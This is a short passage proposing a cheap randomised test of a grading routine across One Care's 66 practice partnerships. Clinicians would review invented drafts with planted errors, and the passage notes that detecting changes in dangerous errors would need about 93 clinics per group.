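A federation of practices could test a routine like this one fairly cheaply. One Care, which serves 66 practice partnerships, could give the routine to a random half of them and, after six months, ask clinicians in every practice to review the same ten invented drafts, each with one planted error. It has too few practices to detect a change in dangerous errors in signed notes, which would take about 93 clinics in each group. If clinicians who had followed the routine caught no more of the planted errors than the others,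 the monthly grading would probably not be worth its 12 hours a year.
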